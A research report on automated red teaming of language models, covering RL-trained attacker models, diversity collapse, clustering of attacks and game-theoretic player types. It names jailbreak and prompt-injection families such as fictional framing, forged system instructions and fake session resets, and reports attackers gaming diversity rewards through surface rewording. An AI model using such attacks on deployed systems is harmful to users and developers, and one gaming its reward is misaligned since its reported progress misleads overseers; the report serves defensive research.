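# Classifying the strategies of learned adversaries with behavioral game theory models

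## Automated red teaming and the idea of player types

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The term comes from military strategy, where a "red" team challenged the plans of a defending force, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming*. For AI, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. To red team a language model, the tester writes messages meant to make it fail. The model might give a forbidden answer, leak a private file, or obey an instruction a stranger has planted in a web page (a prompt injection). Here, the attacker is a model trained or prompted to make another model fail, and the defender is the model under attack.

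People first did this work by hand, and still do. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues for automating it because human exercises take a long time to design and run, and the attacks they produce are too few and too similar to train a more robust model. In a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection contest, OpenAI's trained attacker, also named GPT-Red, found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that gap may reflect working conditions. The technical paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), shows that GPT-5.5, a general model without the special attack training, did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test drafts of its attack on the defender, and far better when it could. The trained attacker, GPT-Red, did better still. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025)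 describes how OpenAI also uses an attacker of this sort to find and patch flaws in its browser agent, a live product.

### How an attacker learns

Such attackers are trained with reinforcement learning. The model produces some behavior, a scorer gives it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of this method for red teaming to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 trained one language model to attack another and used a toxicity classifier's output as the reward.

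Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a loop simple enough to follow with numbers. In each iteration the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 forbidden behaviors. The defender answers all 1,536 of them. A third model, the judge, marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker, and that mark, 1 or 0, is the entire reward. The algorithm then compares every attack with the others that aimed at the same behavior:

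advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks succeed. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attack has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The update makes the wording of successful attacks more probable and that of failed ones less probable, while a small penalty helps limit how far the attacker moves from its starting model. If all 16 attacks succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. The updated attacker then writes the next batch.

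Nothing in this loop requires the attacker to reason about the defender. Tava's prompt contains the forbidden behavior and a statement that the setting is an authorized safety evaluation, but no descriptions or examples of strategies. An attacker earns the same reward for a success whether it has learned to anticipate what the defender guards against or repeats phrasings that have worked. GPT-Red can also send drafts to the defender, read the replies and revise before it submits a final attack, but its reward depends on whether that attack works and respects the rules, not on how the attacker arrived at it.

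The judge can also be wrong. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained attackers against the safety filters of a financial-services system and found that a judge sometimes credited wins that had not happened. In their invented example, the attacker's goal is to obtain a cake recipe, but the reply instead discloses somebody's email address and phone number, and the judge records a break. The disclosure is a failure, but the attacker did not get the recipe. Any account of an attacker's preferences has to start from what the judge actually rewards, which may differ from what the designers intended.

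An attacker's performance is usually measured by its attack success rate. This report defines that rate as the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker seeks, but publications vary in how they count it. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success if at least one of several attacks works. An attacker that succeeds in exactly one of eight attempts on every task would score 100% by that rule and 12.5% by the share of attempts.

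A success rate measures how often an attacker wins, but not how it wins or how it would fare against a different defender. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work. A high success rate may therefore come from a single trick, and evaluators have to describe the attacker's strategies to find out.

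### The vocabulary of games

Game theory offers one way to do so. In a toy example, the attacker can use one of two attack families: fictional framing, which wraps the request in a story, or false authority, which pretends that the message comes from an administrator. The defender can guard well against only one at a time. The table gives the attacker's chance of success, using invented numbers.

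| | Defender guards against fiction | Defender guards against false authority |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses fictional framing | 0% | 60% |
| Attacker uses false authority | 40% | 0% |

A *payoff* is what a player receives for a given combination of choices. For example, the attacker's payoff is 0.6 when it uses fiction and the defender is guarding against false authority. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in a bet between two people.

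Training setups come close to being zero-sum games. On harmful requests, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender a reward of one minus the attacker's score. The two rewards always add up to one, which makes this part of the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. But the researchers also reward the defender for helpful answers to harmless questions, since it could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues likewise reward the defender both for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task. A defender that resists the attack but fails the task loses reward without the attacker gaining any, so the game as a whole is not zero-sum.

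A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the opponent does. If the attacker expects the defender to guard against either family with equal probability, fiction succeeds 30% of the time and false authority 20%, so fiction is the best response. A *mixed strategy* assigns a fixed probability to each action, such as using fiction in 40% of attacks and false authority in 60%. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the toy game's equilibrium, the attacker uses this 40–60 mix and the defender guards against fiction 60% of the time. Both families then succeed 24% of the time, and neither side can do better by switching. The attacker uses the stronger attack less often because the defender guards against it more often.

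### Nagel's guessing game

An equilibrium describes players who already know each other's strategies. People playing a game for the first time rarely do, so experimental economists have looked for other ways to describe their behavior. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports a classic experiment in which groups of 15 to 18 people each simultaneously chose a number from 0 to 100. The person whose number was closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average, such as two thirds, won 20 German marks (about $13).

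When the target is two thirds of the average, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees this, no guess above about 44 makes sense either, and so on down to zero. In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, nobody chose 0. Nagel proposed that people start from 50, the average of random guesses, and take a small number of steps from there. Someone who expects an average of 50 chooses 50 × 2/3, or about 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that way chooses 50 × (2/3)², or about 22. A player who takes n steps chooses 50 × (2/3)ⁿ.

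First-round answers clustered around these values. Almost half were near one step (between 30 and 37) or two steps (between 20 and 25), few fell between those ranges, and at most a tenth were at three steps or beyond. The winning guess would have been about 25, so two steps was close to the best choice, and a player who chose the equilibrium answer of 0 would have lost.

A *player type*, in this tradition, is a rule of that sort: a way of forming a belief about the opponent, together with a best response to it. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, give the simplest general version. A level-0 player picks every action with equal probability, and a level-k player best responds to an opponent of level k−1. (Formal models vary both halves of this.)

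One detail of Nagel's experiment that matters for attackers is how much a player's label depends on the assumed starting point. Nagel also ran sessions in which the target was half the average. In those sessions, a guess of 25 is one step from a start at 50 but two steps from a start at 100, and it is impossible to tell from the guesses alone which start a player used. Nagel included the version with a target of two thirds because the two starting points then predict different numbers. The results were evidence against 100 as the starting point for most people.

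The other detail is that Nagel concluded that reasoning did not deepen when the same people played again, even though their guesses fell from round to round (in one two-thirds group the median went from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3). Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth stayed at two steps. A simpler rule explained the changes better. People whose last guess had been too high relative to the target aimed lower the next time, and those who had been too low aimed higher. About 73% of the adjustments fitted this rule. A trained attacker is like Nagel's players in the later rounds, but with more experience, since it has had dozens of rounds of feedback. Wallace and colleagues observed simple attacks early in training and more intricate ones later, as defenders learned to resist what had worked before. Given Nagel's findings from later rounds, this change may not mean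 that the attackers moved up the levels.

### What would make a description rigorous

Researchers commonly describe an attacker's strategies using semantic clustering. A text encoder maps each attack to a point in space, and attacks that lie close together form a group. The question is whether player types would describe what an attacker has learned more rigorously than these groups do.

The toy game shows why they might. Suppose one attacker uses fictional framing because it assumes that the defender guards at random, which makes it a level-1 player. Another has no view of the defender and uses fictional framing because it has worked so far. Their texts could be indistinguishable, and clustering would then group them together. If the defender starts guarding against fictional framing, the level-1 attacker continues as before, because its belief is fixed by definition, while the other shifts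 toward false authority as fictional framing stops working. A level-2 attacker would have used false authority from the start, reasoning that a defender facing random attacks does best to guard against fictional framing, the more dangerous attack. If attackers differ in this way, the difference is worth knowing, but it can't be identified from texts produced before the defender changed.

"Rigorously" can mean many things. Four tests give it a definite sense, and either method could pass or fail any of them.

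1. *Explicit assumptions.* The method should state what it takes for granted in a form that another researcher can change and rerun. Nagel's starting point of 50 is such an assumption: replace it with 100 and the labels shift in a way that anyone can calculate. A text encoder also embodies assumptions, about which texts count as similar, but these sit in millions of learned parameters.
2. *Labels that data can refute.* A one-step player in the guessing game should answer near 33 when the target is two thirds of the average and near 25 when it is half. Someone who answers 33 both times is not a one-step player, whatever the first answer suggested. With a label such as "mostly fictional framing" it is harder to name the observation that would show it to be mistaken about the attacker, as opposed to the texts already in hand.
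3. *Labels that repeat on a second measurement.* A fresh batch of attacks from the same unchanged attacker should lead to the same label. Georganas and colleagues put a more demanding version of this to human players, asking whether a person's level is a lasting trait that carries over from one game to another.
4. *Prediction of new behavior.* The label should help to forecast what the attacker does in a situation that played no part in assigning it, above all against a defender it has never met. Repeatability does not guarantee this. One could sort attackers by the average length of their messages and get the same answer every time, and still have no idea what they would do next.

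As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted player types to a trained red-team attacker and put the result to tests like these. In what is probably the closest study, *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 people defend a small simulated cloud network against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They assumed the attacker was level zero, the lowest level in the theory, because it learns from its own payoffs and keeps no model of the other player. They did not estimate its level from its choices, and they state that their results do not test the theory.

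Older work specifies the players' levels of reasoning in advance. In *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (2012), attackers and defenders of a simulated power system train one level at a time, each against an opponent from the level below, so the experimenters already know every player's level. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) gives a learning agent a level-k model of its adversary to help it choose well, which is a different task from working out what a given adversary has learned.

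Researchers have also begun to apply this family of behavioral models to language models that play ordinary economic games. *CHBench* (2025) uses them to measure strategic reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) considers whether a model stays at one level throughout a repeated game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) constructs games in which each action corresponds to exactly one depth of reasoning, partly because the models' training data probably includes results from the classic games. For example, a model that answers 22 in the guessing game may have taken two steps of reasoning, or it may be drawing on descriptions of Nagel's work in its training data.

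## Grouping attacks by meaning

Semantic clustering needs only the attack texts themselves, which every red-teaming run produces in bulk, and no list of groups drawn up in advance.

### From texts to named groups

First, a text encoder turns each attack into a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. One popular encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces 768 numbers per text. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings toward similar vectors. Analysts usually measure closeness by cosine similarity:

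cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding distance is one minus this similarity. For example, if each text were represented by only two numbers, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2.

Vectors with 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly, and clustering algorithms tend to work poorly on them, so the analyst often reduces the number of dimensions. UMAP, a common tool for this, finds each point's nearest neighbors and arranges the points in fewer dimensions so that neighbors stay together. It preserves distances between far-apart groups less well.

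A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. In k-means, the analyst picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centers, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Every text ends up in a group, even if it is unlike the others. HDBSCAN finds crowded regions separated by sparse ones. The analyst sets a minimum group size, and the number of groups depends on the settings and the data. HDBSCAN leaves texts in sparse regions ungrouped. Finally, a person or a language model reads some texts from each group and gives it a name, such as role play.

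Every step involves a choice that can change the result. A different encoder changes where the attacks fall in the embedding space, and a larger k splits broad groups. A larger minimum cluster size in HDBSCAN merges small groups into their neighbors or leaves them unlabeled, which can hide a rare but dangerous kind of attack. The analyst also decides whether to include all attacks or only the successful ones.

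Even with fixed settings, the number of clusters can be misleading. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) describes a system that picks a harmful request and a jailbreak tactic from a large library and tells an attacker model to combine them. A small network learns from each result which combinations are likely to work. One version of the network keeps exploring, while an aggressive version concentrates on what has already succeeded. Each version made 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, and the researchers then ran HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of 15, on the requests and tactics behind the successful attacks. The requests formed 14 clusters for the exploring version and 24 for the aggressive one.

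Other figures suggest that the aggressive version found a narrower range of weaknesses, despite its extra clusters. Its successes drew on fewer distinct requests (1,052 against 1,321), and those requests were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.24 against 0.15. Zymet and colleagues attribute the extra clusters to its larger number of successes, 4,500 against 1,552. A topic that accounts for 0.4% of successes would supply about 6 examples in the smaller set, too few to form a cluster, but 18 in the larger one, which is enough. Cluster counts are a poor measure of an attacker's range when the samples differ in size.

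The tactics of the exploring version formed nine families, the largest of which were fictitious framing (31%), role-playing (27%) and obfuscation (22%). These families describe how the attacker asks, while the request clusters, such as mental health and fraud, describe what it asks for. Zymet and colleagues could keep the two apart because their library stores requests and tactics separately, whereas a trained attacker's messages contain both.

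### Topic drowns out strategy

When an encoder embeds a whole attack, the topic influences the vector much more than the strategy does. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with attacks on 50 harmful requests. In one comparison, two attacks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.65, and changing only the request lowered it to 0.35. The numbers shifted with another encoder and another list of strategies, but changing the request always had at least twice the effect of changing the strategy. Clustering a mixed set of attacks will therefore mostly group them by request.

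One way around this is to compare only attacks that share a target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, over 62,000 of them successful. The organizers embedded the records of successful attacks and mapped them in two dimensions with UMAP. They then ran DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN, on a region of the map where all the attacks aimed at one forbidden purchase, and found clusters that "roughly correspond to broader attack strategies". Common strategies in the competition included forged system instructions, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, and false claims that a new session has started.

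The organizers also looked for templates that work on many targets. They linked two attacks only if their similarity exceeded 0.9 and they aimed at different violations, then treated each connected set as a cluster. Because topic affects similarity, texts with different aims can be that similar only if they share most of their wording. But the rule can also put two texts in the same cluster when their similarity is below 0.9. If A and B have a similarity of 0.92, and so do B and C, all three form one cluster even if the similarity of A and C is only 0.85. A cutoff of 0.93 would leave all three unlinked.

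Song and colleagues instead remove the topic by finding the directions in the vector space that indicate which request an attack serves and erasing them. They then measure distance in what remains. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had already reported diversity of style separately from overall diversity. One of its prompt-injection attackers scored 0.21 overall and 0.56 for style. An attacker's measured diversity therefore depends on which differences the analyst counts.

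### Diversity collapse

Many evaluations report one number for how spread out the attacks are instead of grouping them. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines attack diversity as the average embedding distance over all pairs of successful attacks. Against GPT-5.2, the diversity of the tested methods ranged from almost 0 to 0.82, and high diversity did not guarantee a high success rate. One method succeeded 97.5% of the time with a diversity of 0.17, while another had much higher diversity and succeeded 11% of the time. The average includes pairs of attacks on different requests, so some of the measured diversity probably comes from differences in topic.

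Training an attacker for success tends to lower such numbers by narrowing its output to a few kinds of attack, which is called diversity collapse. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed it in attackers that were otherwise strong. Their best attacker, trained with AdvGRPO, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% and 91% of the requests in two standard test sets, up from about 60% before training. It also succeeded on 82% to 93% against three defenders that were not used in its training. But in sampled attacks, a version that sends a single message nearly always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

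Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). They hoped that an attacker with more word choices open to it would also vary its strategies. One remedy adds a bonus when entropy drops too low in the first five tokens, which usually set the attack's framing. The other, called OPEFO, rescales the training updates to keep entropy roughly constant. They trained three attackers that differed only in how training handled entropy, and had each write eight attacks per request.

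| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Word overlap between attacks (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased measured diversity somewhat but lowered the success rate by ten points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but the attacker was still placing each request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A somewhat larger bonus made its output incoherent, and with OPEFO it kept using thrillers. Embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34 without any new strategy that a human reader could see, so a higher score on this metric may not mean more varied strategies.

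Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which reinforces any framing that works and does not encourage alternatives. They conclude that a remedy probably needs a signal "defined in strategy rather than token space", such as a reward for strategies that earlier attacks have not used, but they did not build such a signal.

Collapse also matters for defense, because developers train defenders on the attacks that attackers find. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrow range of attacks left their defender weak against an older family of role-play jailbreaks. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) cite a more direct result from prompt injection. After developers added machine-generated attacks built on only two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an attack family absent from that training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and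 Psounis also note that OpenAI's GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

### Tava's measurement of the collapse

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the collapse and track it through training. In three runs with different random seeds, the attacker went through 24 updates and the defender through 12. After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 forbidden behaviors that it didn't train on. Tava summarized them as Attack Diversity Retention (ADR):

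ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

For each behavior b, d_b(u) is the mean embedding distance between the attacks after update u, and d_b(0) is the same distance for the untrained attacker. The ADR is the sum of d_b(u) over behaviors divided by the sum of d_b(0) over the same behaviors, so a value of 1 means that the attacker has kept all of its original spread. Distances are measured only between attacks on the same behavior, so differences in topic have little effect. In the second run, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60 at the last update.

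Before training, Tava defined collapse as ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval falling below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. None of the three runs met this criterion after four or eight rounds, but all three did after twelve, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. By the last update, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58% to 81% of behaviors, up from 4% or less before training. In two runs, diversity at first rose well above its starting level, reaching 1.66 in one, so a measurement early in training could have led to the opposite conclusion.

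Tava also tracked which strategies succeeded. It compared each successful attack with seven short descriptions of attack families and labeled it with the nearest one, rather than letting clusters emerge. Hypothetical framing, which covers fiction and thought experiments, made up none of the untrained attacker's successes, 14% of those in the first three training batches and 63% in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content as a translation, list or piece of code, fell from 65% to 16%. The starting figures are rough because the untrained attacker succeeded only 20 times.

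The runs also differed in a way that ADR did not show. At the end of the first run, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successful attacks. In the third run its share was 32%, contextual manipulation (a harmless-looking backstory) made up 30%, and two other families made up most of the rest. Yet both runs finished with an ADR of 0.63. The two measures use different samples (successful training attacks for the family shares, all valid attacks on the 26 test behaviors for ADR), but an evaluator who saw only the ADR would still have thought the two attackers equally narrow.

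Longer text probably explains part of the decline in ADR. Even before training, pairs of longer attacks were closer together in the vector space than pairs of shorter ones, and the average attack grew by 16% to 107% during training. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The confidence intervals were still below 1, so some narrowing remains, but they all now extended above 0.75, and no run would have met the criterion on this version of the measure. The correction is incomplete because nearly all the later pairs in two runs fell into the longest length category, which had no upper limit.

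Each message gets only one family label, even if it combines several techniques. The labels come from the same encoder as ADR, so they are not independent evidence, and no human checked them. Attack length doesn't seem to explain the shift, because hypothetical framing rose from at most 16% of successes to at least 62% in each group of short, medium and long attacks.

The stopping point also depended on the results. Tava decided to stop after the twelfth round for budget reasons, but made that decision when the latest readings in all three runs were already below 0.75. Stopping then makes the result look firmer than it is, because readings fluctuate and a later one might have been higher. In the first run, for example, ADR had earlier recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Tava therefore treats the intervals as descriptive. The direction of the result is credible, given three similar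 runs and the earlier report by Bullwinkel and colleagues, but the exact size of the loss is much less certain.

In a follow-up, Tava asked where in training the narrowing starts. The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen defender, with an ADR of 0.50 after twelve updates, compared with 0.89 when the defender trained too. There was only one run of each kind, so the size of the gap could be luck, but the frozen run shows that collapse can happen without any change in the defender. The cause therefore need not be a defender that learns to block all but a few attacks. Successful attacks were less varied than the full set from the first update onward. New attacks that resembled earlier successes won 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so an algorithm that reinforces success will concentrate on attacks similar to those that have already worked.

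### When diversity earns a reward

If an attacker is rewarded for embedding distance to encourage diversity, it can earn the reward with any change that moves the vector, and rewording an attack is easier than finding a new strategy. Damianakis and Psounis cite work on RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which found that surface edits could inflate diversity scores based on embeddings or tokens and that RL-Hammer tended to settle on one pattern. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that the attackers in its experiments could satisfy diversity terms by rewording a few strategies, while their estimated coverage of a set of unseen attacks stopped improving during training.

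Newer methods try to reward strategies more directly. *PIPETTE* keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far and rewards attacks that fall outside it. Song and colleagues have a language model label the strategies in each attack, reward those that are rare in the rest of the batch, and add a second reward for distance, measured after erasing the topic. Only attacks that already work well enough can earn either reward. Their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest alternatives. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *STAR* that methods working directly on text tend to produce similar prompts, so they search for strategies in a model's internal activations instead.

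Damianakis and Psounis instead count how many of the 34 techniques in a published taxonomy yield at least one successful attack. Rewording an attack can't raise this count unless the labeler mistakes it for a different technique. But a taxonomy omits any technique its compilers didn't think of, and a model that assigns the labels can make mistakes that an attacker in training will learn to exploit.

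### What clustering does well

Methods that cluster the data directly, such as HDBSCAN, don't need a predefined list of categories. If an attacker uses a new kind of attack often enough, it may form a new cluster, which someone can then read. Player types are less useful for finding new attacks, because an analyst has to define the available actions before estimating how players choose among them.

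Clustering also doesn't require knowing the payoffs. An analyst who fits a type needs to know roughly how well each attack family works against each defense, which takes many trials to measure. Clustering can start with a set of texts whose author and target are unknown.

Developers can use the clusters to repair models, since each cluster is a set of examples they can read, test against and train on. In the competition, the organizers searched for universal attacks, and one template of the kind they found broke 58% of the tested behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a single fix might have removed many vulnerabilities. Song and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional framing and Claude Opus 4.6 to requests broken into steps, so the two developers have different weaknesses to fix first.

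Measures of this kind can also be repeatable. Tava measured each final attacker twice, and the two ADR values never differed by more than 0.03. However, the two batches shared between 47% and 74% of their texts, so this was an easier test than a completely fresh sample would be.

### What the texts leave out

Clustering groups attacks rather than attackers, so analysts describe an attacker by the share of its attacks in each cluster, often counting only successes. When only successes count, the profile also depends on the defender. Suppose an attacker uses fictional framing in half of its attacks and false authority in the other half. If fictional framing works 60% of the time and false authority 20%, fictional framing accounts for three quarters of the successes. Against a defender with the opposite weaknesses, it accounts for one quarter, even though the attacker behaves identically. This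 probably explains the contrast between GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, since Song and colleagues' attacker writes all its messages in advance and never sees the defender's replies.

The profile also doesn't show why the attacker chose its attacks. Tava's attacker may have moved to hypothetical framing because it was repeating what had won, or because the defender had learned to refuse format transformations, which left hypothetical framing as the better option. Tava also raises the possibility that the judge favored some kinds of attack. Any of these would produce the same shift in the labels. Freezing the defender helps separate the first two explanations, but that requires a new experiment.

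An attack also doesn't show what the attacker expected the defender to do. Some attackers write out their reasoning first, and an analyst could cluster that instead. But Bullwinkel and colleagues reward their reasoning attacker for thinking that is concise, committed to the attack and faithful to the objective. This reward partly shapes what the attacker writes, so the written reasoning may not reflect any belief that guided the attack.

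The natural forecast from a cluster profile is that the attacker will keep using the same mix of attack families. If the attacker has finished training and gets no feedback from the defender, this forecast is correct apart from chance variation, and no theory of the attacker's reasoning could improve on it. The forecast becomes unreliable when the attacker can read replies and revise its attacks, or continues training against a new defender. To predict how the mix will change, an analyst needs the payoff of each attack family against each defense and a rule that predicts the attacker's next choice from its beliefs or experience. Given several candidate rules, the analyst could group attackers by which rule makes their choices most likely, instead of by the distance between their texts.

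## Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models

Behavioral game theory models how people actually play games. Its level-k and cognitive hierarchy models restrict what a player believes about its opponent, and its quantal response models make the player's response to its beliefs noisy. A model can also do both.

### A game with three attack families

A slightly larger version of the earlier toy game shows how the models differ. The attacker picks attack family A, B or C, and the defender simultaneously picks one family to guard. The numbers are again invented.

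| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B | Defender guards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attacker uses B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attacker uses C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each entry is the attacker's chance of success, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower. If the attacker always used A, the defender would always guard A, and the attacker would then do better with B. Both sides therefore have to mix in equilibrium.

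Let q_A, q_B and q_C be the probabilities that the defender guards each family. Attack A succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.5q_A, because guarding it lowers its chance from 0.6 to 0.1. The corresponding values for B and C are 0.5 − 0.4q_B and 0.4 − 0.3q_C. An attacker that mixes all three must find them equally good, so all three expressions equal some common value v. Solving each for its q, and requiring the three to add up to one, gives

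(0.6 − v)/0.5 + (0.5 − v)/0.4 + (0.4 − v)/0.3 = 1

The solution is v ≈ 0.355. The defender guards A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15, and the attacker succeeds 35.5% of the time whichever family it uses.

The attacker's mix has to make the defender indifferent between guarding A, B and C. Guarding A lowers the overall success rate by 0.5p_A, where p_A is the probability that the attacker uses A, and guarding B or C lowers it by 0.4p_B or 0.3p_C. These amounts are equal when the attacker uses A, B and C with probabilities 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43 (which sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The weakest attack, C, is the most common because guarding C prevents little harm per attack, so the defender will do it only if C attacks are frequent.

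### Level-k

A level-k player works out its choice through a finite chain of guesses. If u(a, d) is the attacker's success rate when it uses a and the defender guards d, then for every level from 1 up

a_k = the attack a that maximizes u(a, d_(k−1))

d_k = the guard d that minimizes u(a_(k−1), d)

At level 1, u is an average over the level-0 opponent's three options, each with probability one third.

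Against a uniform defender, A succeeds 43.3% of the time, B 36.7% and C 30%, so the level-1 attacker uses A. The level-1 defender guards A, because it is the most dangerous of three equally likely attacks. The level-2 attacker expects the defender to guard A, so it uses B. The level-2 defender expects to face a level-1 attacker, which uses A, so it also guards A. Repeating this reasoning for higher levels gives the following table.

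| Level | Attacker expects a guard on | Attacker uses | Defender expects | Defender guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any, equally | A | any, equally | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | A | B | B | B |
| 4 | B | A | B | B |
| 5 | B | A | A | A |
| 6 | A | B | A | A |

The attacker's choices repeat every four levels from there on, so a single choice cannot reveal the level.

No attacker above level 0 uses C, the most common attack in equilibrium. C is a best response only to a defender that varies which family it guards. For example, if the defender never guards C, then C is the best attack only if the defender guards A at least 40% of the time and B at least 25%. A level-k attacker above level 1 is certain that the defender guards one particular family, in which case A or B is always a better attack than C. An attacker that had learned the equilibrium mix would use C in 43% of its attacks,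 and a level-k analysis could explain these only as errors or as level-0 behavior.

A higher level isn't necessarily better. Against a level-1 defender, which guards A, a level-2 attacker uses B and succeeds 50% of the time. A level-4 attacker expects a level-3 defender, which would guard B, so it uses A and succeeds 10% of the time.

The pure level-k model has no parameters apart from the level, or the share of players at each level if it describes a population. But it gives zero probability to everything except the best response, so one stray attack would refute it. The version that *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) tests on human data therefore includes errors. A player at level k best responds with probability 1 − ε_k and otherwise picks at random among the remaining actions, but does not expect others to make errors. This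 version stops at level 2 and has four parameters: the shares of levels 1 and 2, and an error rate for each.

### Cognitive hierarchy

The level-k belief that everyone else is exactly one level below becomes stranger as the level rises. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), a level-k player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Players know the relative frequencies of those levels, and their only error is to ignore anyone who reasons as far as they do or further. Camerer and colleagues base this assumption on evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

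The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A level-k player's belief about the share of level h, for every h below k, is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

A level-k player then best responds to the average behavior of the lower levels, weighted by g_k. The Poisson form means that f(k)/f(k−1) equals τ/k, so the share of players at each level, relative to the level below, falls as k rises. Camerer and colleagues chose it partly because working memory limits how far people can reason. The Poisson form also needs only one parameter, τ, instead of a separate share for every level. In four of the five data sets they checked, letting the shares up to level 7 vary freely improved the log likelihood, a measure of fit, by less than 1%.

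With τ = 1.5, the value Camerer and colleagues proposed for many games, level 1 is 1.5 times as common as level 0. A level-2 attacker therefore believes the defender is level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. It expects a guard on A with probability 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 ≈ 0.73, and on B or C with probability 0.13 each. Its expected success is 23% with A, 45% with B and 36% with C, so it uses B, as it would under level-k. It would use A only if τ were below about 0.17, because nearly all lower-level defenders would then guard at random.

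The two models make different predictions at higher levels. Under level-k, the level-3 defender guards B because it expects only level-2 attackers. In the cognitive hierarchy, it also expects level-1 attackers, which are more common and use the more dangerous attack, so it guards A. When τ is 1.5, defenders at levels 1 to 5 all guard A, and fewer than one player in 200 is above level 5, so attackers at every level from 2 up use B. In general, one more step at high levels of the cognitive hierarchy changes a player's beliefs very little, so neighboring levels come to behave alike. Under level-k, the choices in this game keep changing as the level rises.

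In a population of attackers with τ = 1.5, 22% are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 44% at higher levels. Their combined predicted choices are 41% A, 52% B and 7% C. These predictions are sensitive to τ, which Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated from pooled human data to be between 0.51 and 0.59. At τ = 0.55, the predicted shares are 51% for A, 30% for B and 19% for C, so A replaces B as the most common attack.

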